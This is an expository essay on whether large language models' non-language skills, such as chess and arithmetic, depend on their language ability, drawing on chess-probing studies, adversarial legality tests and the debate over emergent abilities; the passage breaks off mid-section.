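# Are the Non-Language Capabilities of Large Language Models Linked to Their Language Ability?

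## What the question asks and what would count as a link

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Such models write fluent prose, which is roughly what they are trained to do, but many can also multiply numbers, continue a number series or play chess. How those skills relate to a model's command of language is an open question. A model may get better at arithmetic because it gets better at English. Both may improve for some outside reason, such as more training data, or one network may hold several skills that have little to do with each other. The answer matters for forecasting what a new model can do, because a language test would be a good guide to the other skills in only some of these cases.

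### How a language model works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small model with 1.48 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its vocabulary has 100,278 tokens. Each token enters the network as a list of 2,048 numbers, which 16 layers revise one after another. In each layer, 16 attention heads weigh the earlier positions in the text and bring in information from those with high weights. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, expanding its list to 8,192 numbers and then shrinking it back to 2,048. After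 the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

The tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back take up about 0.41 billion of the parameters. The other 1.07 billion do the rest of the computation. Nobody assigns any of them to grammar or arithmetic, so any specialisation in the finished model develops during training.

That training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for a token to which the model gave probability *p* is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 nats (the unit of this measure) if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average penalty is the prediction loss. A verb ending and a word that completes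 a factual statement incur the same penalty if the model gave them the same probability. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, notes that ordinary text contains such statements, including "the capital of Italy is Rome" and "two plus three is five".

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but often follows instructions badly. Post-training comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in full a fairly typical post-training sequence, which the Allen Institute for AI used for its open Olmo 3 models. The institute trained the base model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many of these outputs are solutions to problems whose answers a program can check.

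### What counts as language ability

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of language competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It lets a speaker say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with "are", even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in real situations, and it draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of events and social understanding. To tell someone "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a speaker needs to know a rule about drinking and apply it to a person, and grammar provides neither the rule nor the reasoning.

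Formal competence is easier to measure by itself than functional competence. The BLiMP benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model scores a point when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model that reached 86% after training on about as much language as a child might hear, compared with 89% for people. They judge modern models' formal competence in English to be near human level and call their functional competence patchy. Their assessment of functional competence covers models up to early 2024 and is out of date, at least for mathematics.

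Asking whether a language model's non-language capabilities are linked to its language ability only makes sense if "language ability" means formal competence. Functional competence already includes reasoning and knowledge, so it would be linked to reasoning almost by definition.

The line between formal and functional competence is hard to draw, though, especially for meaning. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, argue that the distinction needs more justification and that semantics blurs it. Mahowald and colleagues deal with this by splitting semantics. They count the meanings of words and of their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. This settles the easy cases but helps less when a model completes "The ice cube he left in the sun had" with "melted", which could reflect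 knowledge of the word "ice" or of how ice behaves.

Leivada and colleagues also doubt that models have mastered form at all. They show ChatGPT missing agreement errors and then giving nonsensical explanations for its verdict, but these are individual exchanges with a 2023 chatbot. Asking a chatbot to judge a sentence also differs from BLiMP's method of comparing the probabilities of two sentences, so the failures do not refute the BLiMP result. They do show that a "language score" depends on the testing method.

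A further objection to the comparison is that a text model cannot show thought without words, as van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models*. A person with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, can do so, for instance by composing music. Researchers test models' common sense and social reasoning in sentences, and nobody knows how much of the score comes from the model's handling of those sentences, so the tests confound language and thought. This is a serious problem for skills tested through stories, but much less of one for skills that can be tested with bare symbols.

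### What counts as a side quest

"Side quest" is an informal term from games in which a player can leave the main story for an optional task. Commentary on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, has used the phrase "instrumental side quest" for abilities that a system picks up only because they help with its main task. Here, a skill counts as a side quest if a person can state the task without natural language and nobody trained the model for it.

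Chess meets the language requirement because a list of moves fully specifies the problem. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues observe in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that chess notation, unlike natural language, describes a simple, constrained and deterministic domain. Arithmetic and number sequences also qualify, since "347 × 29 =" and "3, 6, 12, 24" are complete problems. The usual tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, do not qualify because they present the task as a story. Computer code is a borderline case because its grammar is formal but programmers fill it with English names and comments.

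The requirement that nobody trained for the skill concerns the developers' intentions, and it is easy to confuse with emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by model size, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. But an unplanned skill can improve smoothly with size, and developers can deliberately train for a skill that only large models learn. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) comes closer to the idea of a side quest with its claim that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a byproduct of increasing investment.

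Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) warn that in-context learning, the ability to complete a task from a few examples in the prompt, also confounds claims that a model acquired an ability without being taught it. If a tester shows a model five solved number series and it then solves a sixth, the model may have learned partly from those examples.

Developers' intentions have changed a good deal since the early reports. In March 2023, Quanta Magazine listed multiplication and writing executable code among abilities that seemed to have little to do with analysing text. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped list dozens of such behaviours, told the magazine that the possibility of language models doing such things "was never discussed in any literature that I'm aware of". Less than three years later, both skills were ordinary training targets. The Olmo 3 team pretrained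 its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion curated to improve performance on code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. It included worked reasoning in that mix to prepare the models for post-training, and then trained them for mathematics and code again.

Ettinger and colleagues report that on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model of the previous Olmo generation scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scored 78.1%. The two models differ in much besides their mathematical data, so the gain has no single cause, but it is not an accidental by-product of predicting web pages. Olmo is not unusual in this. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international expert report of that name, lists mathematics and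 programming among the areas of greatest progress and says that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

Training a model in a skill is different from training it on the exact test questions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that every post-training stage of Olmo 3 includes a significant amount of mathematics and reasoning, but found little exact overlap between the public post-training data and its own four- and six-digit test equations. A model trained in arithmetic may therefore be working out sums it has not seen, although the test equations could have appeared in pretraining.

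So whether a skill is a "side quest" depends on the model. Multiplication could be a side quest in a model from 2022, but it is not one in Olmo 3. Outsiders cannot apply the definition to many commercial models because the companies do not publish the training data. Mahowald and colleagues similarly complain that closed models make it hard to tell a general improvement from training on the task in question.

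### Why an unplanned skill need not depend on language

Nolfi argues that training a model to predict text indirectly builds cognitive skills that nobody planned, because the model needs those skills to make sense of the preceding text and predict the next words accurately. In his example, the best guess at what a character in a story says next depends on what the character wants and which events the character knows about. He compares the process with evolution, which selects only for replication but produced walking and flying, and with robots that came to communicate when researchers selected them for foraging.

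He adds three conditions that make the indirect route work for text. Prediction error reliably measures a system's knowledge and skill. Written language is fairly predictable, because small differences do not grow into large ones as they do when a robot moves through a physical environment. There is also a huge amount of text to learn from.

Nolfi then argues that skills acquired in this way end up integrated, since each helps prediction only so far as it works with the others. If that held for every skill, we would have reason to expect side quests to be entangled with language. But his examples are factual recall, which people can query in plain English, and reasoning about characters in stories. Prose mixes those with language in nearly every paragraph. In a chess record, the next move depends on the position, and English grammar doesn't help predict it. Indirect acquisition explains why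 a text predictor might acquire chess skill, but not whether that skill has anything to do with the predictor's English.

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recommends understanding large language models through their training task, which is predicting the next word in internet text. For a non-language capability, that means asking which text the skill helps a model predict, and whether good grammar helps it predict the same text.

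### Three meanings of "linked"

Someone who calls two skills linked may mean that their scores correlate, so that models with better grammar also multiply better. They may instead mean that language ability produces the other skill or is necessary for it. Or they may mean that the model uses the same layers and attention heads for both. People often confuse these claims and cite evidence for one in support of another.

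Language and non-language scores can correlate even when the non-language ability does not depend on language and shares no machinery with it. Suppose a company trains a small, a medium and a large model, each on more text than the last, and the text includes both novels and worked sums. The models score 70, 80 and 90% on a grammar test and 20, 50 and 80% on multiplication, which is a perfect correlation. A researcher then trains a fourth model on the sums alone. It multiplies as well as the large model but cannot produce an English sentence. Another researcher finds the attention heads that handle grammar in layers 3 to 6 of the large model and switches them off. Its multiplication score stays at 80%, because multiplication runs through layers 10 to 12. The scores of the first three models correlated because the larger models had trained on more text, which improved both abilities.

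Common causes of this sort occur in practice. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared AI safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of them correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) also uses differences between models, to find out how many underlying abilities a set of test scores reflects. Such comparisons can establish a correlation, but they aren't enough alone to identify its cause.

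One kind of link can also exist without another. A model might need explanations in English to learn multiplication, but end up with a multiplication circuit that uses none of the parts for grammar. An attention head that copies earlier tokens could help predict both a repeated name in a story and a repeated digit in a sum, although neither skill needs the other. Researchers therefore need to test for dependence both during learning and in the finished model.

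| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Claim it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across models | Give many models the same language and non-language tests | Correlation | A common cause, such as more training text |
| Training history | Test one model repeatedly as its prediction loss falls | Correlation over time | Whether the earlier skill helped the later one or only came first |
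| Training data | Add or remove one kind of text and train again | Dependence during learning | Which internal parts do the work |
| Transfer | Train further on one kind of task and test another | Dependence during learning | Whether the gain came through language or through something else the tasks have in common |
| Ablation | Switch off parts of the network and see which skills suffer | Dependence in the finished model, and shared machinery | Whether the damage was specific or general |
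| Circuit tracing | Find a set of parts that is enough to reproduce the behaviour on each task, and compare the sets | Shared machinery | Whether the skills needed each other during learning |
| Rewording | Pose the same problem in other words, another language or bare symbols | Dependence of the visible skill on the wording | Whether the skill itself changed or only the model's access to it |

Several of these methods look for a dissociation, in which one ability is damaged, absent or improved while another stays the same. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess and do arithmetic, and Mahowald and colleagues base their formal–functional distinction partly on this kind of finding. A dissociation in one direction is weaker evidence than it looks. If damage to the grammar heads spares multiplication, grammar may only be the more fragile of the two. The evidence is much stronger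 if researchers can also disrupt multiplication without affecting grammar.

Even if language and thought use separate mechanisms in an adult, that does not show that they developed separately. Leivada and colleagues make this point about patients, and it applies to networks as well. Switching off attention heads tests only what a skill depends on now, so finding out what it needed in order to develop requires training again under different conditions. One full training run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at the rental price Ettinger and colleagues assume, so such experiments mostly have to use small models.

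## Chess as a test case: a skill learned from game records in text

Chess suits experiments on small models. A game record uses few symbols and no sentences, so a researcher can train a network on games alone and test how well it learns to play without language. Its moves are also easy to score, because the rules determine whether a move is legal and a chess engine, a program built to play the game, can evaluate how good it is.

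### Why predicting moves rewards tracking the board

Players and websites publish chess games as plain text in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A PGN file gives the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". Web crawlers collect these files for pretraining, and developers sometimes add them deliberately. Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* mentions a confirmation that GPT-4's training data included a collection of games by players rated above 1800, which makes it doubtful that GPT-4 learned chess only incidentally.

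The notation leaves out most of the position. "Nf3" records that a knight moved to the square f3, but not where it came from or what stands on the other squares. Suppose White has knights on b1 and f3, and d2 is empty. Either knight could go to d2, so if the one on b1 moves there, the move is written "Nbd2". If Black had already captured the knight on f3, the same move would be written "Nd2". A network that has kept track of both knights can give the right letter a high probability, and will have a lower prediction loss than one that has not, so training favours keeping track.

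Memorising games helps only for the opening moves. Karvonen randomly sampled 100 games played by a model he had trained and found that by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data. From then on, the model has to rely on something more general than memorised games.

### A language model that could play

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-following model, and users soon discovered that it played decent chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes connecting it to the chess site Lichess. Carlini's program sent the model a PGN header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far, and read the next move from the model's continuation. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. It also beat Carlini, a casual player, while GPT-4 could not finish a game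 against him without making several illegal moves.

Carlini gave no rating, but others soon estimated one on the Elo scale used in chess. A player's expected score against an opponent is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings expect half a point per game, and a player rated 400 points above the opponent expects about 0.91. Karvonen puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800, and *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate by Acher of around 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either rating would make the model a respectable club player.

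Two of Carlini's tests showed that the model played differently from an engine. In the "Bongcloud", a joke opening, White brings the king out on the second move. A good reply is to develop the pieces, but the model brought out its own king, probably because people who meet the Bongcloud online often answer it that way. Carlini also gave the model puzzle positions with two histories, the real game and a legal but absurd sequence of moves that reached the same position. The history should make no difference to an engine, which needs only the current position, but the model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd history.

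Carlini offers two explanations for the drop. The absurd moves may have looked like weak play, in which case a good predictor should continue with weak moves. Or they may have disrupted the model's internal record of the board. His experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model's internals to check.

### Models trained only on games

Researchers can look inside networks they train themselves. Karvonen's starting point was Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The network had 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so it could learn the rules but had no good play to imitate. It predicted legal moves accurately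 in games it had not seen. The same methods gave poor results on human games, but Li's team had only about 130,000 of those.

Karvonen suspected that training on human games had failed for lack of data, and he tested this on chess with networks of 25 and 50 million parameters, which he called Chess-GPT. One training set held 5 million games in which the engine Stockfish, rated about 3200 Elo, played White against weaker or equal versions of itself. Another held 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read one character at a time from a vocabulary of 32 and never received the rules or a picture of the board. After a day of training on four consumer graphics cards, the 50-million-parameter model played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. With a few more days of training, one model reached 1500.

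*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* later re-tested a Karvonen model and estimated its rating at 2000 when it played White but only 1301 overall. The study attributes the gap to training games in which the strong engine always played White. The model plays well on the side whose moves were good in the training data, which fits Carlini's description of a predictor that continues the game record it is given.

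Chess-GPT learned to track a chessboard and play at the level of a modest club player from training data that contained no sentences, so neither skill requires natural language. This is good evidence against one kind of link, in which a network needs language ability to acquire the skill.

A general model, however, may not learn chess separately from language. Its training data mixes chess games with opening guides, annotated matches and forum arguments, and it uses the same parameters for all of them. English explanations might speed up its learning, or parts of the model that first developed for prose might also help with chess. Karvonen also trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on an equal mix of web text and chess games. It learned to play and still produced plausible text, so one small network can hold both skills. He reports no measurements of its English or of how much the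 two skills overlapped inside it, and leaves the experiment as a suggestion for future work.

### Reading the board out of the network

To test whether Chess-GPT tracks the board position, Karvonen used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input.

1. Feed the finished network many games and pause at a fixed point, such as the full stop before each of White's moves. Save the list of numbers, *h*, that one chosen layer has produced there.
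2. Use ordinary chess software to work out what really stands on each of the 64 squares at that moment. There are 13 possibilities: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, or nothing.
3. For each square and each possibility, train a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is highest for the correct answer. Only the probe learns in this step. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
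4. Test the probe on games it has not seen.
5. Repeat everything on a network with random parameters that has had no training.

The last step guards against crediting the network with what the probe could guess. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe can score well without any information about the game. Karvonen's probe classified 70.6% of squares correctly on the untrained 16-layer network, and 99.2% over 10,000 games on the network trained with Stockfish games. The probe can only compute weighted sums, so it could hardly have reconstructed the board from the moves by itself, and the trained network must already have done most of the reconstruction.

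The network seems to store the board from the point of view of the player about to move. When Karvonen trained a single probe on both players' turns to identify white and black pieces, accuracy fell to 86%. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had found the same "mine or theirs" scheme in Othello-GPT, where earlier linear probes for black and white discs had failed. Chess-GPT also contained information about the players' strength. A probe distinguished players rated below 1516 from those above 2029 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% on an untrained network. One would expect this if a player's strength helps predict the next move.

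### Whether the network uses the board it holds

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers usually check by intervening on the network. The probe's weights for "white knight on f3" define a direction in the network's internal numbers. A researcher can subtract the component along that direction partway through a computation, so that the probe classifies f3 as empty, and let the remaining layers run. If the network uses this representation, it should stop predicting moves by that knight. Karvonen had not run this test when he first reported his probes, and said that it would strengthen the evidence. He and several of the Othello researchers have since argued that the board representation does affect the choice of move.

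Balogh and Jelasity dispute this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They call a chess model sound if it makes a legal move after every possible legal sequence of moves, and they searched for counterexamples. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had an adversary play White. At each turn, it chose the legal move that made the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

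None of the 24 networks was sound. The adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against those trained on random games. The network trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction failed in a little under 40%. But its failure rate rose to 86% when each game began with 30 random moves by each side, which produced positions unlike those people usually reach. Even against an opponent that moved at random, it made an illegal move in 50% of those games, compared with 11% after familiar openings.

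These figures count games with at least one illegal move, so they conflict less with a 99.8% rate of legal moves than they seem to. A player who makes 40 moves a game at that rate, with independent errors, will break the rules in about 8% of games. Perfect soundness is also a very demanding standard. The jump on unfamiliar positions is more worrying, because the rules are the same there. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, even though the number of moves already played should not affect a network that works from the current position.

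Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the board state that a probe reads guides the network's choice of move. If it did, an adversary that confused the probe should also cause illegal moves. Against the network trained on human games, this adversary caused fewer illegal moves than random play did, about 6% compared with 11%. When it did cause one, the probe had usually read the position correctly. They conclude that in most of their models, the board state read by the probe has no causal role in the prediction.

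I would not go quite that far on this evidence alone.

 

Their probes read the network's last layer, where it is about to output a move and may no longer use the board. Karvonen's probes of his 16-layer networks read layer 12, and he found that the board became readable at around layer 11. A network could use the board in its middle layers and keep only an unused trace of it in the last. Interventions and probes at every layer of the same networks would help test this.

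Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues that they lack a reliable model of the world. He cites, among other examples, illegal moves by systems that can recite the rules of chess. The probe results count against the strongest form of this objection, because a weighted sum of the network's activations could not correctly identify the contents of 99% of squares if the network had no representation of the board. The adversarial results support a weaker form, in which the network holds much information about the board but does not reliably apply the rules to it.

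### Familiar and unfamiliar positions in general models

Researchers can't inspect commercial models this way, so they vary the positions instead. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate group, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the unfamiliar group, they placed pieces at random, subject to basic rules of validity. Each model received a one-line text description of the position and had to name the best move.

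Illegal moves became much more common as the positions became less familiar. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, but these include answers in invalid notation, which made up 14.4% of its replies overall. Some of Claude's failures may therefore come more from errors in writing the move down than from errors in applying the rules.

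Pleiss and colleagues also measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Allowing GPT-5 a moderate amount of reasoning cut its average loss by 72%. It then lost about 12 centipawns per move in familiar positions, which is strong play, but 299 in unfamiliar ones, roughly the value of a knight. It also used about five times as many tokens on the unfamiliar positions. The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, but their figures allow another interpretation, because reasoning produced its largest absolute gains in the unfamiliar positions. Positions with randomly scattered pieces may also be harder, and the study did not compare GPT-5 with human players. As the researchers say, the illegal moves are better evidence of poor generalisation than the centipawn losses, because the same rules determine legality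 in every position.

The format of the input also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from the same family as the one Carlini tested, gave illegal moves in 75% of these positions. Carlini had already noticed that his model played well only when it received the full text of a game.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses 3,500 questions in five categories, from basic rules to choosing the right comment on a position, to try to locate the failures more precisely. GPT-5 answered 79.3% correctly with reasoning and 44.0% without. With reasoning, it scored 97% on the rules but only 40% on judging which side stood better and by how much, where guessing would give 20%. Some of its errors began with misreading the position, such as by including pieces that were not there. Scores improved significantly when the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. At least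 part of the apparent weakness at chess therefore comes from difficulty in working out the position from a line of text.

High scores can also be misleading. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network, on about 13.4 million pairs of a position and its best move, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. KinGPT solved 74.5% of 300 checkmate puzzles, while ChessGPT solved 16.1%. ChessGPT, which is a different model from Karvonen's Chess-GPT, is a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing about chess. KinGPT also found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with a reported 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason about chess in words. This second comparison is less direct because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

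Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT's results show that a puzzle score doesn't prove general chess understanding, let alone that language contributed. They don't show that the larger models solve puzzles in the same way. KinGPT isn't simply repeating memorised answers, because Tang removed the test positions from its puzzle training data. A version trained on 54,681 positions, all from engine games, found the best move in puzzles just 2.2% of the time. The small amount of training data may explain this low score as much as the use of games instead of puzzles.

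### How well current general models play

In late 2025 most general models were still poor chess players. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Models specially trained for reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The latter group lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the procedure for making a move, and those losses are weak evidence of how well they play chess. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached about 758 Elo against a calibrated engine. Chessdom reported that the same model had won an exhibition tournament between general models on Kaggle in August 2025, so the standard of the field was not high.

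Results from 2026 are better but uneven. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) gave nine models 559 Lichess puzzles and the legal moves in each position. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55%, GPT-5.6 Luna 32% and Claude Haiku 4.5 12%. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost and mostly used low reasoning settings, so these are not the best scores available. Puzzle scores are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Epoch AI tested players, mostly rated between 1700 and 2400, on a different set of puzzles, and the best two got 75%.

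*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, from chessbenchllm, gives the highest ratings for general models. It rates Gemini 4 Carbon, which it lists as a November 2026 release, at 2243 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 2178. People with these ratings would be strong club players, but the first rating is based on 13 games and has a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449, and Lichess ratings tend to be a few hundred points higher than those on some other sites. chessbenchllm gives models a text drawing of the board and the full move history, and lets them retry after an illegal move. Kolasani's team withheld the history, so the gap between 758 and 2243 comes partly from differences in the rating scale and in the help models receive, not only from better models.

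 Specialised training still goes further: *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates its own chess-trained Llama model at 2630, which is grandmaster strength.

The best general models also play differently from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which produced its move directly as the next piece of text. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In ChessQA, GPT-5 averaged about 9,100 tokens per question with reasoning and 1,200 without. If those written steps help the model choose its move, a current model's chess could depend on language in a way that Chess-GPT's never did. But they may not help. Tang cites experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better after the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with incorrect or incoherent ones.

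## How better text prediction produces skills nobody planned

Chess-GPT was trained only on chess games, so its entire task was to predict moves. A general model's training data has chess, sums and number series scattered through a far larger amount of prose, and the training program scores the model's predictions on all of it the same way. How that score is calculated helps explain how a model can pick up a skill that nobody planned, and why its developers may not notice.

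### One average for grammar, facts and sums

For a text of *T* tokens, the prediction loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The sum covers every position in the text.

The formula uses only probabilities, so the loss falls in the same way whether a model gets better at grammar, geography or completing "23 + 45 =".

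The average can also be split by kind of token:

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …

Each *w* is the share of tokens of one kind, and the *L* beside it is the average loss on those tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires addition. Early in training, the model's loss on these tokens is 3 nats, so it typically gives the right answer a probability of about 5%. Later, the loss on them falls to 1 nat, a probability of about 37%. The model has gone from getting almost no sums right to getting many right, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.00002 nats. If the overall loss was 2.2 nats, that is a change of less than one part in 100,000, which is too small to see on a graph.

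Common patterns affect the average loss much more. If one token in ten depends on some point of grammar, and the loss on those tokens falls by 0.1 nats, the average loss falls by 0.01 nats, which is 500 times the effect of learning to add.

A model can still learn a rare skill, because large training sets contain many examples of it. One token in 100,000 of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3 would be 59 million tokens. But the overall loss is a poor measure of any one skill. It can stay almost flat while a model learns to add, or fall a lot because the model gets better at spelling and punctuation.

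### The dispute over sudden jumps

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes, showed a mismatch of this kind. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, improves predictably with scale over more than seven orders of magnitude. But GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition stayed near chance from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then improved abruptly.

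Wei and colleagues, who defined emergence by model size, collected dozens of such cases, several of them from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. One of these tests covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until the model reached 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. LaMDA, a Google model, improved sharply only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers.

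Scores on some language tests also jumped, and at larger model sizes than arithmetic scores did. The size at which a score jumps therefore does not neatly separate language from other skills, even though the smaller models that failed at arithmetic already wrote passable English. In the Word in Context test, for example, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but, given one worked example, did no better than guessing on this test. Google's PaLM eventually beat chance with 540 billion parameters and roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-3 had needed for three-digit sums.

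The model size needed for a skill can vary with training. Wei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. Writing the steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. Better training data can also reduce the size needed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. They start with a model family whose loss per token falls smoothly as the models get larger. If the loss on a digit is *ℓ*, the probability of getting that digit right is *e*^(−*ℓ*), which therefore rises smoothly. But researchers usually give a point only when the whole answer is right. If the answer has *n* digits and errors are independent, the chance of that is the probability for one digit raised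 to the power *n*. For a five-digit answer, raising the probability for each digit from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 3% to 59%.

| Loss per digit (nats) | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

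If only perfect answers count, the first row shows almost no ability and the third shows a capable model, but counting wrong digits in the same outputs shows steady improvement. Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because the model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced accuracy with a count of the edits needed to correct each answer, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. They also generated more test questions, because a model that gets one in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance.

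They then looked at cases of emergence that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the answer. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in the abilities of image-processing networks by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every skill develops gradually. Four model sizes are too few to show much about what happens between them. A model can also get more digits right without making progress on the whole method of multiplication. The last digit of 36 × 41 depends only on 6 and 1, so a model could learn to predict that digit long before it could multiply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a related objection, that how a score relates to mastery of the task matters as much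 as whether the score is continuous. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford team had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The metric argument mostly removes evidence against a link between arithmetic and language. A sudden jump in arithmetic alongside steady progress in English would have suggested that the two develop separately. If the jump comes from the scoring, though, both may have been improving steadily all along. That would happen whether one depended on the other or they only shared a cause.

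Lu and colleagues make a stronger claim about language, concluding that apparently emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. Language would then contribute to these skills, but their conclusion doesn't establish how much it contributes, or whether a task written only in symbols needs it at all.

### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is a rough measure of how much a model has learned, since a small model trained for a long time can overtake a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted test scores against prediction loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).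 They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, six in each language.

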